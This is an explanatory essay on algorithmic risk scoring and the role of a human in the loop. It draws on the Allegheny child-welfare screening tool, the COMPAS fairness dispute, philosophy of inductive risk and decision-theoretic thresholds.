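# Human judgement and machine calculation in risk scoring: the case for and against a human in the loop

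## Risk scores and the people who use them

A risk score is a number or band that indicates how likely a defined harm is in a given case. Judges see such scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and child-welfare staff see them when they decide which family to visit. Usually a computer calculates the score from recorded data and a person makes the decision. A person who decides each case after seeing the machine's output is called a human in the loop, and people have long disputed whether one is needed and for what purpose. Supporters point to facts that no database holds and to the need for somebody who can answer for the result. Critics point to older comparisons of clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, in which the statistical predictions mostly did better.

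Even a perfectly accurate risk score would settle only part of a decision. If a harm has a 20% chance of happening, someone must still decide how bad it would be, how much certainty to demand before acting, and what to do.

### A hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect. The line took 15,768 of these reports, called referrals, in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). State law requires the county to investigate some referrals, such as allegations of physical or sexual abuse. For the rest, staff can choose to "screen in" the referral, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) gives neglect, truancy and parents' drug use as examples of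 these discretionary referrals. There were 11,751 of them in 2017.

A call screener spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical referral, questioning the caller and checking county records on everyone involved, including jail bookings and earlier reports. A supervisor then decides whether to investigate. A study of the office before it had a score found that staff had screened out one in four of the children whom a statistical model would have sent for investigation. They had also screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those led to a child entering care within two years.

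In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns the records into a score from 1 to 20 for each child on the referral. Staff see the highest score, and the supervisor keeps full discretion.

### What the number means

The score predicts an outcome, the recorded event that its designers trained it on. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the outcome in the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018, is a court-ordered removal from home within two years of the referral. The county's human services department, on its public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is only a proxy for harm, since some harm never comes to light and no court acts on it. Vaithianathan and her colleagues, who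 built the model, concede that true rates of maltreatment are very hard to establish, so they compared the scores with hospital records. They found that children in high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for injury. The link was weaker for black children (1.41 times the odds) than for others (1.89).

The same team tested the model on past referrals that the county had investigated. Scaled to 1,000 referrals, their percentages come to roughly these counts:

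| | A child removed within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or how common the outcome is before anyone looks at a score, is 211 in 1,000, about 21%. The 125 flagged families who kept their children are false positives. The 98 unflagged referrals that were followed by a removal are false negatives. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, observe that a missed case can end in a child's death, while a needless investigation burdens a family and often stigmatises it. A false positive here means only that no removal followed the flag. Some of the 125 families may have needed help, and an investigation may have averted a removal. The counts also leave out families whom staff screened out, a gap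 that statisticians call selective labels.

Counting correct answers is a poor way to judge such a tool. The county would be right 777 times in 1,000 with the flag and 789 times if it flagged nobody, but flagging nobody would find no endangered children. This problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. In the large western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, courts removed children in only about 2% of the cases that reached a screening team. If Allegheny's flag worked equally well there, catching 54% of removals and wrongly flagging 16% of the other cases, it would find 11 of the 20 removals in 1,000 referrals and raise 155 false alarms.

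Any such count depends on where the flag is set, so researchers prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which does not. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The second Allegheny model has an AUC of 0.76, so it ranks about three in four such pairs correctly. An AUC is easy to inflate by accident. The developers first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for the original model, then found that siblings had been split between the training and test data. The county's corrected figure was 0.70.

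A model can rank people well and still be wrong about their level of risk. Halving every probability it gives leaves its AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that of 100 released defendants given a 10% risk of reoffending, about ten reoffend. Few validation studies in criminal justice report calibration, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). An Allegheny score is even harder to interpret, because it is a rank. A score of 20 means that the child is in the top 5% for predicted risk, and one has to look up separately that about 55% of referrals with such a child ended in removal. Calibration can also differ between groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues found signs that their model scored non-black children slightly too high relative to black children.

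A threshold is the level of risk at which the county treats a case differently. The high-risk flag appears when the top score exceeds 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. A low-risk flag, for scores under 11 where every child is at least 12, recommends closing the referral. It would apply to about 41 referrals in 1,000, and about three of those would end in removal. Lowering the high-risk threshold would catch some of the 98 missed cases but also produce more false alarms. The county cannot determine from the data how many false alarms it should accept to avoid missing one child, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Decision theorists have a formula that derives the threshold from how bad each error is relative to the other. For the first version, the county set the high-risk threshold to catch as many as possible of the children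 at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury.

### Overrides and rubber stamps

An override is a human decision that departs from the score or its recommendation. Overrides at the Allegheny hotline were common from the start. The first version of the scoring tool labelled its highest-scoring referrals "mandatory screen-ins", but in the first full year staff investigated only 63% of them. They also investigated about 30% of the referrals with the lowest scores. Some of these overrides were surely mistakes, but others may not have been, because the score measures only one of several considerations. A supervisor may know, for example, that an investigator visited the same family last week.

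The opposite failing is rubber-stamping, where a person approves the machine's output without examining the case. A supervisor who rubber-stamped the 238 flags in the table would send investigators to all 125 of the false positives. Accepting every flag does not prove rubber-stamping, since a supervisor who studied every file might do the same. The time spent on each case is better evidence. Screening teams in the western county have an hour for up to four referrals. With four, they have about 15 minutes for each, which is enough to read a file but not to check much of it.

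### Simple models, mostly

The second Allegheny model is a LASSO regression, a method that discards most of the available variables, here keeping 126 of 451, and gives each remaining one a fixed weight. Two methods that were more complex, built from hundreds of linked decision trees, had nearly the same AUC, and the developers chose the simpler model partly because staff could find faults in it more easily. Tools of this kind are called actuarial, which in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) means that they rely on associations in past data between an outcome and a set of risk factors.

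Many risk tools are simpler than Allegheny's. The most common system in American child protection, Structured Decision Making, adds and subtracts points on a form. In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most instruments in use rest on old statistical techniques, and they could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest this is because a handful of predictors, such as age, criminal record and pending charges, leaves little for a more advanced method to detect. Text contains more information, and people now also use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to score risks. A language model can process a caller's whole account, while a regression needs it reduced to a set of fields. Most of the field evidence on human oversight comes from the older tools, so it may not apply well to language models.

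### Scoring a case and scoring a scenario

The hotline score asks how likely one kind of event is for one child. Engineers more often score scenarios, the ways in which a system might go wrong. Their standard account comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

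R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, work through a case in which ships take on liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and warns the control room, where operators can act before the plant shuts itself down. The analyst's list has to include the scenario in which the AI misses the leak.

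People often multiply probability by consequences to get a single figure for risk, a shortcut that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives alongside the triplets. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred to say "probability and consequence". A 1-in-10 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a thousand deaths both give 0.1 expected deaths, yet a regulator might have good reason to treat them differently. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) make the same criticism in *Beyond the Triplet* and add that no probability can explain why one harm should count for more than another.

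In these terms, the hotline model estimates p for a scenario that its designers chose, but it does not estimate x. Every removal counts the same in its training data, whether the child spent two weeks in care or ten years. Severity has to enter through the choice of outcome, the threshold, or the judgement of the person on duty.

### What the person is there to do

A person can do four different jobs around a score, and arguments about human oversight often go wrong by treating them as one.

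People can make the value judgements before any case arrives, by choosing the outcome to predict, the threshold, and the default action. The first Allegheny tool also predicted whether a family would be reported again. The developers dropped that outcome in part because the extra scores added no information about injuries, but also because repeated calls could reflect a custody dispute and because reporting was the most racially disproportionate step in the process. The last reason is at least partly about fairness.

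People can also supply facts that the model lacks. The model in Haim and Vaithianathan's county is designed not to use the current call, so the screening team must consider what the caller has just described. Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man with a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, but whoever put it there would have. They also distinguish frequency, a count over repeated trials, from probability, a degree of belief. The 55% that goes with a score of 20 is a frequency among past referrals, and a screener who has just spoken to a frightened teacher may reasonably hold a different belief about this child. But the same contact with a case that gives people extra facts also exposes them to noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge can see remorse or a gang tattoo that no model records,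 but that demeanour and the judge's own fatigue can also sway the prediction.

Another job for the human is to catch the machine's errors. A fault in the first Allegheny tool fed zeros into some of its calculations, so staff saw wrong scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence from real working conditions that people can catch such errors, though most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and all came from one office.

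Finally, somebody has to answer for the decision. A family that wants to know why an investigator came to the door needs a person or an office that can give reasons and correct mistakes. Allegheny's rules impose this duty unevenly, because a supervisor must give written reasons for screening out a high-risk referral but not for letting the default stand.

### In, on and over the loop

Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that the user makes the final decision with recommendations or input from AI. The Allegheny hotline fits this definition. The PDPC advises organisations to decide how much human involvement they need based on the severity and probability of harm, which amounts to scoring the risk of an AI error.

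With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. DPEX Network's *Part I*, an essay on human oversight, gives the example of software that plans delivery routes while a manager watches for exceptions. It recommends this arrangement for bounded, reversible work of medium risk. A hotline run this way would automatically open an investigation for every flag unless a supervisor stopped it. People over the loop govern the system as a whole and may never handle a case. Allegheny's managers do this too when they read monthly quality reports, commission outside evaluations or have the model rebuilt.

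The slogan "keep a human in the loop" therefore covers two claims, that people should set the values a score serves and that a person should review each scored case. A county could accept the first and reject the second by holding public hearings on the outcome and the threshold, then automatically investigating every family above the threshold. It could also do the reverse and have caseworkers review every result from a points form with weights set elsewhere, such as Structured Decision Making, which uses the same weights across many states and counties. If reviewers make a good model's decisions worse, that is evidence against case-by-case review but not against public hearings. The claim about values has its own difficulty, because it depends on being able to separate estimating a risk from valuing it.

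## Philosophical arguments about whether a risk estimate can be free of values

Philosophers have argued over that separation since the 1950s, though they had in mind estimates made by scientists. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s tried to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the time by distinguishing the discovery of an idea from its justification. A scientist's background might affect which ideas occurred to her, but only reason and evidence were supposed to count when she tested them.

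### How sure is sure enough?

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter the testing too. His argument runs in four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
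4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Rudner argues that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not just as citizens. He gives the example of a drug that might contain a toxic ingredient. Before accepting that the amount isn't lethal, we would want to be very confident, because a mistake could kill people. In his other example, we would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now use the term inductive risk for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the error has consequences.

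Statisticians regularly face this risk. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) gives the example of a study of whether a chemical causes cancer. The researchers calculate a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw, and they need a cut-off for calling the result significant. With a looser cut-off, they will wrongly label more harmless chemicals as carcinogens, but with a stricter one they will miss more real carcinogens, and they cannot determine from the data which mistake is worse.

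The argument allows only some values to bear on a claim. Magnus lists them: the benefit of believing the claim if it is true, the harm of believing it if it is false, and the corresponding harm and benefit of not believing it. The list excludes how desirable it would be for the claim to be true. A child-welfare director who is short of investigators therefore cannot treat the shortage as evidence that fewer children are in danger, though she can let the harm of needless visits affect how much evidence she wants before concluding that a particular child is in danger.

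### Handing over a probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. He thought they should instead work out how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, and leave any decision based on that probability to whoever has to make it.

His example, which Karaca (2021) retells in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, concerns a polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor is considering it for a child and a vet for a monkey. If a scientist puts the chance of active virus at 1 in 5,000, the vet might reasonably go ahead while the doctor sends for another batch. If the scientist had to call the vaccine either safe or unsafe, she would be imposing one user's standard on the other. Giving a probability avoids this, because the doctor and the vet can each combine it with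 their own utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each result would be.

People who defend risk scores usually have this division in mind, with a model in the scientist's place. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* shows how the division would apply to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the maker's guide for practitioners, the tool handles assessment, the first of five steps, and people do the interpreting, planning and acting. A court might use a high score to refuse bail or to offer a defendant extra support. Those uses differ in the same way as the child and the monkey did, so it seems right for the tool to supply only the number and for the court to supply the values.

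In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. In it, the council told agencies that regulate chemicals to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and managing it. Assessors ask whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the substance people encounter, and then describe the resulting risk. Managers decide what to do, taking account of costs, law and politics.

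The Red Book described risk assessment as requiring judgement. An assessor must choose at dozens of points between assumptions that the evidence leaves open, such as whether to count benign tumours in laboratory animals as a sign of cancer. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write guidelines for them in advance. It also advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation. So even the official version of Jeffrey's division included some policy in the scientific assessment.

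Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, and she can be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders think this misdescribes what a probability is. On their view, someone who is 70% confident of rain simply has that degree of confidence, and she has made no decision whose consequences she could weigh. Opponents answer that real scientists do not already have a probability for every hypothesis and have to settle on one. Johnson grants that this answer may not apply to computers, which might come closer to the ideal reasoner.

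But a risk score is more than a state of mind. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones, and a risk score is public in that sense. A county commissions a model, tests it and decides that its numbers are good enough to give to staff, which looks a lot like acceptance. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) points out that Jeffrey himself saw "great difficulties" in the view that now carries his name.

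### The choices behind the number

Rudner's reply is easier to assess after looking at how people arrive at a probability, as Heather Douglas did in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the paper that brought the argument back into fashion. She argued that scientists run inductive risk when they accept data, methods and interpretations, well before they accept a conclusion. Her main case was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Groups of pathologists who read the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancers risks overstating the danger and burdening industry, while counting them as benign risks exposing the public. Anyone who later calculates the risk at a given dose starts from those counts. In *Acceptance, Values, and Probability* (2015), Daniel Steel used the point against Jeffrey, arguing that a scientist must accept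 some data, background knowledge and a statistical model before calculating a probability.

Jeffrey's defenders can reasonably reply that the pathologist could report a 60% chance that a slide shows cancer, and the next scientist could carry that uncertainty through to the final result. Nobody can do this for every judgement in a long study, and each new probability would need assumptions of its own. Still, a scientist can often check how much the final figure changes when she changes a doubtful assumption. If it barely changes, that assumption carries little inductive risk. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that climate models contain so many methodological choices that nobody can remove the influence of values from their probabilities. Wendy Parker has replied that this exaggerates how much social values influence the estimates. The size of that influence is partly an empirical question,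 and it will differ from one model to the next.

Choices within a model also differ in how much they matter. The Allegheny developers' preference for a simple regression probably changed few scores by much, but their decision to stop predicting repeat reports changed what the scores measured.

These choices also limit what a person at the end of the process can do. Magnus observes that people who rely on an opaque algorithm cannot compare its trade-offs with their own values, because they don't know what the trade-offs are. If an engineer cut corners to meet a deadline, the trade-offs may not reflect anybody's considered values. He borrows the term "value inertia" for the persistence of old choices in instruments and conventions after people have forgotten them. Jeffrey's doctor could apply her own utilities to the vaccine, but she would still be relying on a test that had the laboratory's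 choices built into it.

### Error costs in training

Karaca argues that values enter more directly, through the way engineers train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two groups. During training, the computer adjusts the model's weights to make its total loss on past cases as small as possible. Loss is a penalty for errors, and somebody has to decide how large the penalty is for each kind of error.

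His example is a bank sorting loan applicants. The bank can wrongly reject a customer who would have repaid, or wrongly accept one who will default. Suppose that, on the same past applications, one model makes 30 wrongful rejections and 10 wrongful acceptances, while another makes 10 and 20. If both errors cost the same, the second model is better, with 30 errors against 40. If a wrongful acceptance costs five times as much, the first is better, with a loss of 80 against 110. With the same data, the bank's choice of model depends on how much risk it is willing to take.

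This is a problem for the idea that values enter only after the model has produced its output. It applies most clearly to tools like the one in the example, which outputs a verdict and no probability. The bank could instead train a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, then consider its costs when choosing a threshold, as Jeffrey would presumably have advised.

Even so, a probability model needs a loss function, the formula that sets the penalty for each error, and different formulas weight errors differently. Squared error penalises mistaking a 50% risk for 59% a hundred times as heavily as mistaking a 1% risk for 0.1%. Logarithmic loss, which is equally standard, penalises the two mistakes about equally. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice would hardly matter, since both formulas reward the true probability. With a limited model, the choice affects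 where the errors occur. Someone worried about rare catastrophes has a non-statistical reason to care about the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

### Recidivism tools and fairness

In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) identifies value judgements throughout the design and use of tools that predict reoffending. Developers decide how to frame the problem, which data to use, and how to balance accuracy against how well people can understand the model. They also choose a conception of fairness, the form of the output, and how much to disclose when the tool goes into use. He concludes that such systems depend on values in much the same way as human decisions do.

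The choice about fairness became notorious through the risk-scoring tool COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of the tool and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Later analyses found that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a tool puts defendants in a high band, where 60% reoffend, or a low band, where 10% do, and these percentages hold in two groups, A and B. If reoffending is twice as common in group A, the tool must put a larger share of that group in the high band, so it also wrongly labels a larger share of the people in group A who don't reoffend.

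| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| Defendants in the high band | 600 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders in the high band | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Reoffenders in the low band | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The risk bands mean the same thing for everyone, yet a member of group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be placed in the high band as a similar person in the other group. Mathematicians have proved that, outside special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates, no tool can be equally calibrated across groups and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives. Someone therefore has to choose which of these measures to prioritise. According to Johnson, people who give priority to false positives are repeating Rudner's argument. They think a wrongful high-risk label does so much harm to black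 defendants that courts should demand more certainty before applying it.

Jeffrey's division applies fairly well here, because the 60% and the 10% are correct for both groups and the dispute is about what a court may do to people based on those figures. It becomes a dispute about the estimate only if developers change the model to even out the error rates. The number then reflects more than the chance of reoffending, and a judge who still reads it as that chance alone will be misled.

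### Value-laden in principle?

Karaca and Biddle identify particular decisions, but Johnson argues more broadly that not even a superhuman engineer with no interests of her own could build a value-free learning algorithm for use in the real world. Any finite set of data fits infinitely many rules, so to pick one, a learning algorithm needs assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple rules. Defenders of value-free science accept this but say the assumptions can all be epistemic, meaning they serve only the search for truth. Johnson, building on the philosopher Helen Longino, replies that nobody can separate epistemic values from other values.

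One version of the reply concerns how people justify their assumptions. Johnson argues that social values underlie both a preference for agreement with established theory, which sounds purely scientific, and a preference for novelty. If the established theories have ignored women, a scientist who insists on agreement helps to keep women overlooked, and one who prefers novelty has a political reason for it. The other version is that an assumption can take on the values of its surroundings. The US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism between men and women. For about twenty years doctors prescribed women nearly twice the dose they should have had, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Treating the male body as the standard case was simpler, but Johnson thinks this simplicity came from adopting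 an existing social hierarchy.

The Ambien story is less decisive than it looks, because the assumption that one dose suited everybody was also false, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy had reason enough to check it. Social values may well explain why nobody did, but that still leaves a usable distinction between a false assumption and one that is objectionable for some other reason.

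Sterkenburg thinks arguments of this kind are too quick. The assumptions that bridge the gap between data and conclusion can be beliefs about the subject rather than general virtues like simplicity. His example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. They designed it so that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would also operate everywhere else, because a stroke looks much the same wherever it falls. Their reason was epistemic, since they thought this was true of handwriting and the design made the network more accurate.

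Sterkenburg gives a similar answer to Ravit Dotan, whose 2021 argument for values rests on the "no free lunch" theorems. These show that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. Dotan infers that we cannot choose between methods on accuracy alone, and that values from outside science are natural candidates for guiding the choice. Sterkenburg replies that a designer can choose using what she knows about her actual situation. That knowledge may have no ultimate justification, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century about all reasoning from experience, but moral and political values would not provide one either.

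Sterkenburg concedes that LeCun's team trained the network on squared error for convenience, because their method could not work directly with a plain count of misread digits, and that designers make many such choices that no evidence forces on them. He also accepts that values affect which problems people tackle and which data they collect, and that the boundary between stating a problem and designing an algorithm to solve it is blurry in practice. He leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument against value-free algorithms. He claims only that algorithm design involves epistemic reasons as well as non-epistemic ones, not that algorithms are value-free.

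That modest claim is more useful than Johnson's sweeping one to anyone who has to oversee a risk score. If everything in a model is value-laden, a county board can't tell which choices to examine. The board needs a say in the choices that move families or defendants across a threshold, but not in a mathematical shortcut that barely changes the scores. The choice of what to predict often has the largest effect on who crosses the threshold.

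### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems use software to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile.

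The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and by that measure it treated the groups alike, since black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on black patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. Leaving race out of the model's inputs did not help, because the disparity was in the outcome the model predicted.

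The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

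Neither a different threshold nor better calibration could have fixed this. Jeffrey's user supplies utilities for a hypothesis that someone else has chosen, and here the designers chose the wrong one. Part of their mistake was factual. They in effect assumed that cost tracks illness equally well for everyone, which anyone with the records could have tested. But correcting that assumption does not settle what the score should predict. A programme might serve the sickest patients, those who would benefit most from extra care, or those whose emergency admissions it could prevent. These are different people, so a hospital has to decide whom the programme is for before a statistician can say who is likely to qualify.

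### What survives of Jeffrey's division

Once people have chosen the outcome, the data and the measure of error, whether a model's predictions match what happened is a question of fact. Karaca accepts this part of Jeffrey's view and thinks that Douglas extends the role of values too far. He separates a model's fit to its test data, measured by comparing predictions with recorded results, from whether that fit is good enough for the intended use, which depends on the users' values. The health algorithm supports this distinction. Its manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the disparity, and the two sides could count chronic conditions without agreeing about justice.

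Jeffrey's argument against verdicts also holds up. A verdict of "high risk" depends on someone's standard for what counts as high, and a court choosing whom to detain may need a different standard from a charity choosing whom to help. Both can use a calibrated probability. Johnson objects that most systems go on to classify people, and that judges tend to defer to a score however modestly its makers describe it. Both points are fair reasons to change what the tool displays and how courts use it, but they don't show that the probability itself was a disguised value judgement.

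The supplier of a risk estimate cannot be neutral, because the estimate always depends on how people defined the outcome, which records they kept and how they built the model. A child welfare hotline supervisor who sees a score of 20 can decide how much weight to give a 55% chance that the child will be removed from home, but she cannot convert that figure into the chance that the child will come to harm.

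## What decision theory says about error costs, thresholds and discretion

A supervisor who knows that a child has a 15% chance of coming to harm must still decide whether to send an investigator or close the referral. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a rule for that choice once someone has judged how bad each kind of mistake would be. It also shows when she would do better to depart from the rule, though the conditions for doing so are stricter than they first appear.

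### From error costs to a threshold

Let p be the chance of harm, C(FP) the cost of a false positive (here a needless investigation) and C(FN) the cost of a false negative (a child in danger whom nobody visits). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the supervisor investigates, she is wrong only when the child was safe, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). If she closes the referral, she is wrong only when the child was in danger, so her expected cost is p × C(FN). Investigating is cheaper when

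p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP),

which rearranges to p > t, where

t = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless investigation. If a miss is as bad as nine needless investigations, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is as bad as three, the threshold is 25%. A threshold of 50%, which many people would pick by instinct, is right only if missing a child is just as bad as one needless investigation. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) credits the formula to a 1980 article on clinical decisions by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

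Suppose that a hotline receives 1,000 referrals, each about one child, and that a calibrated model sorts them into four bands.

| Risk in the band | Referrals | Children who will come to harm | Children who will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 576 |
| 15% | 240 | 36 | 204 |
| 30% | 110 | 33 | 77 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With a 10% threshold, the hotline investigates everyone outside the lowest band. Raising the threshold to 25% also excludes the 15% band from investigation. The losses below are in units of one needless investigation.

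| Threshold | Needless investigations | Missed children | Total cost if a miss costs 9 | Total cost if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 301 | 24 | 517 | 373 |
| 25% | 97 | 60 | 637 | 277 |

The better threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a child compared with making a needless visit. The 25% threshold produces fewer errors, 157 against 325, but choosing it for that reason assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad.

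The formula can also be used to infer the ratio of error costs from an agency's decisions. An agency that investigates the 30% band and ignores the 15% band is acting as if a miss were between 2.3 and 5.7 times as bad as a needless investigation, even if no one there has discussed the ratio. A shortage of investigators can force a county to act on a ratio it would not have chosen. Who should set the ratio is a political question, which researchers have put to the public in surveys and deliberations.

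In practice, correct decisions also have costs, and an investigation may fail to protect a child. The formula still holds if each cost is measured as a difference. C(FP) is then the added cost of investigating a safe family rather than leaving it alone, and C(FN) is the added cost of not investigating when a child is in danger. Suppose a miss costs 9 but an investigation prevents the harm only half the time. C(FN) is then 4.5, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%, and the 15% band falls below it. So an agency that doesn't know how much good its investigations do can't set its threshold properly, however well it predicts harm.

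The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. If the true rate of harm in the "15%" band were 8%, investigating cases in that band would be a mistake at a 10% threshold. One ratio also may not suit every harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether courts should apply a lower threshold to violent crime than to other offences. The formula implies that they should if failing to prevent a violent crime is worse, relative to detaining somebody needlessly, than failing to prevent another offence.

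### One threshold, unequal errors

As the dispute over COMPAS showed, groups with different base rates can have different error rates even when a flag means the same thing in each. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the exact relation. It involves three quantities besides the base rate p:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome.
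- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives

FPR = TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV × p/(1 − p).

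Suppose that in each of two groups, a tool catches 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct. If 20% of the first group reoffends, the false positive rate there is 10%. If 40% of the second group reoffends, the rate there is 27%. To lower the second group's rate to 10% while still catching 60% of its reoffenders, 80% of the tool's flags in that group would have to be correct, so a flag would mean an 80% chance of reoffending in the second group and a 60% chance in the first.

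Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, while the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. With these figures, the equation implies that about 62% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants flagged as high-risk reoffended. If a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. She found that the gap in false positives persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had few earlier offences.

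A finer score does not avoid the problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let x be the average score of people who will not have the outcome and y the average score of people who will. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which means x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

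If x and y must be the same in two groups with different base rates, then p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, and the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score is perfect.

Handing the decision to a person does not avoid the problem either, because Chouldechova's equation applies to any method of sorting people into two categories. If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a judge's decisions to detain are right equally often in both and catch the same share of future offenders, her false positive rates will differ just as a tool's would, although people are less likely to calculate hers.

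### The broken leg

Once somebody has set the costs, nothing so far requires a person to look at individual cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic reason for looking at them in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In his example, an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation.

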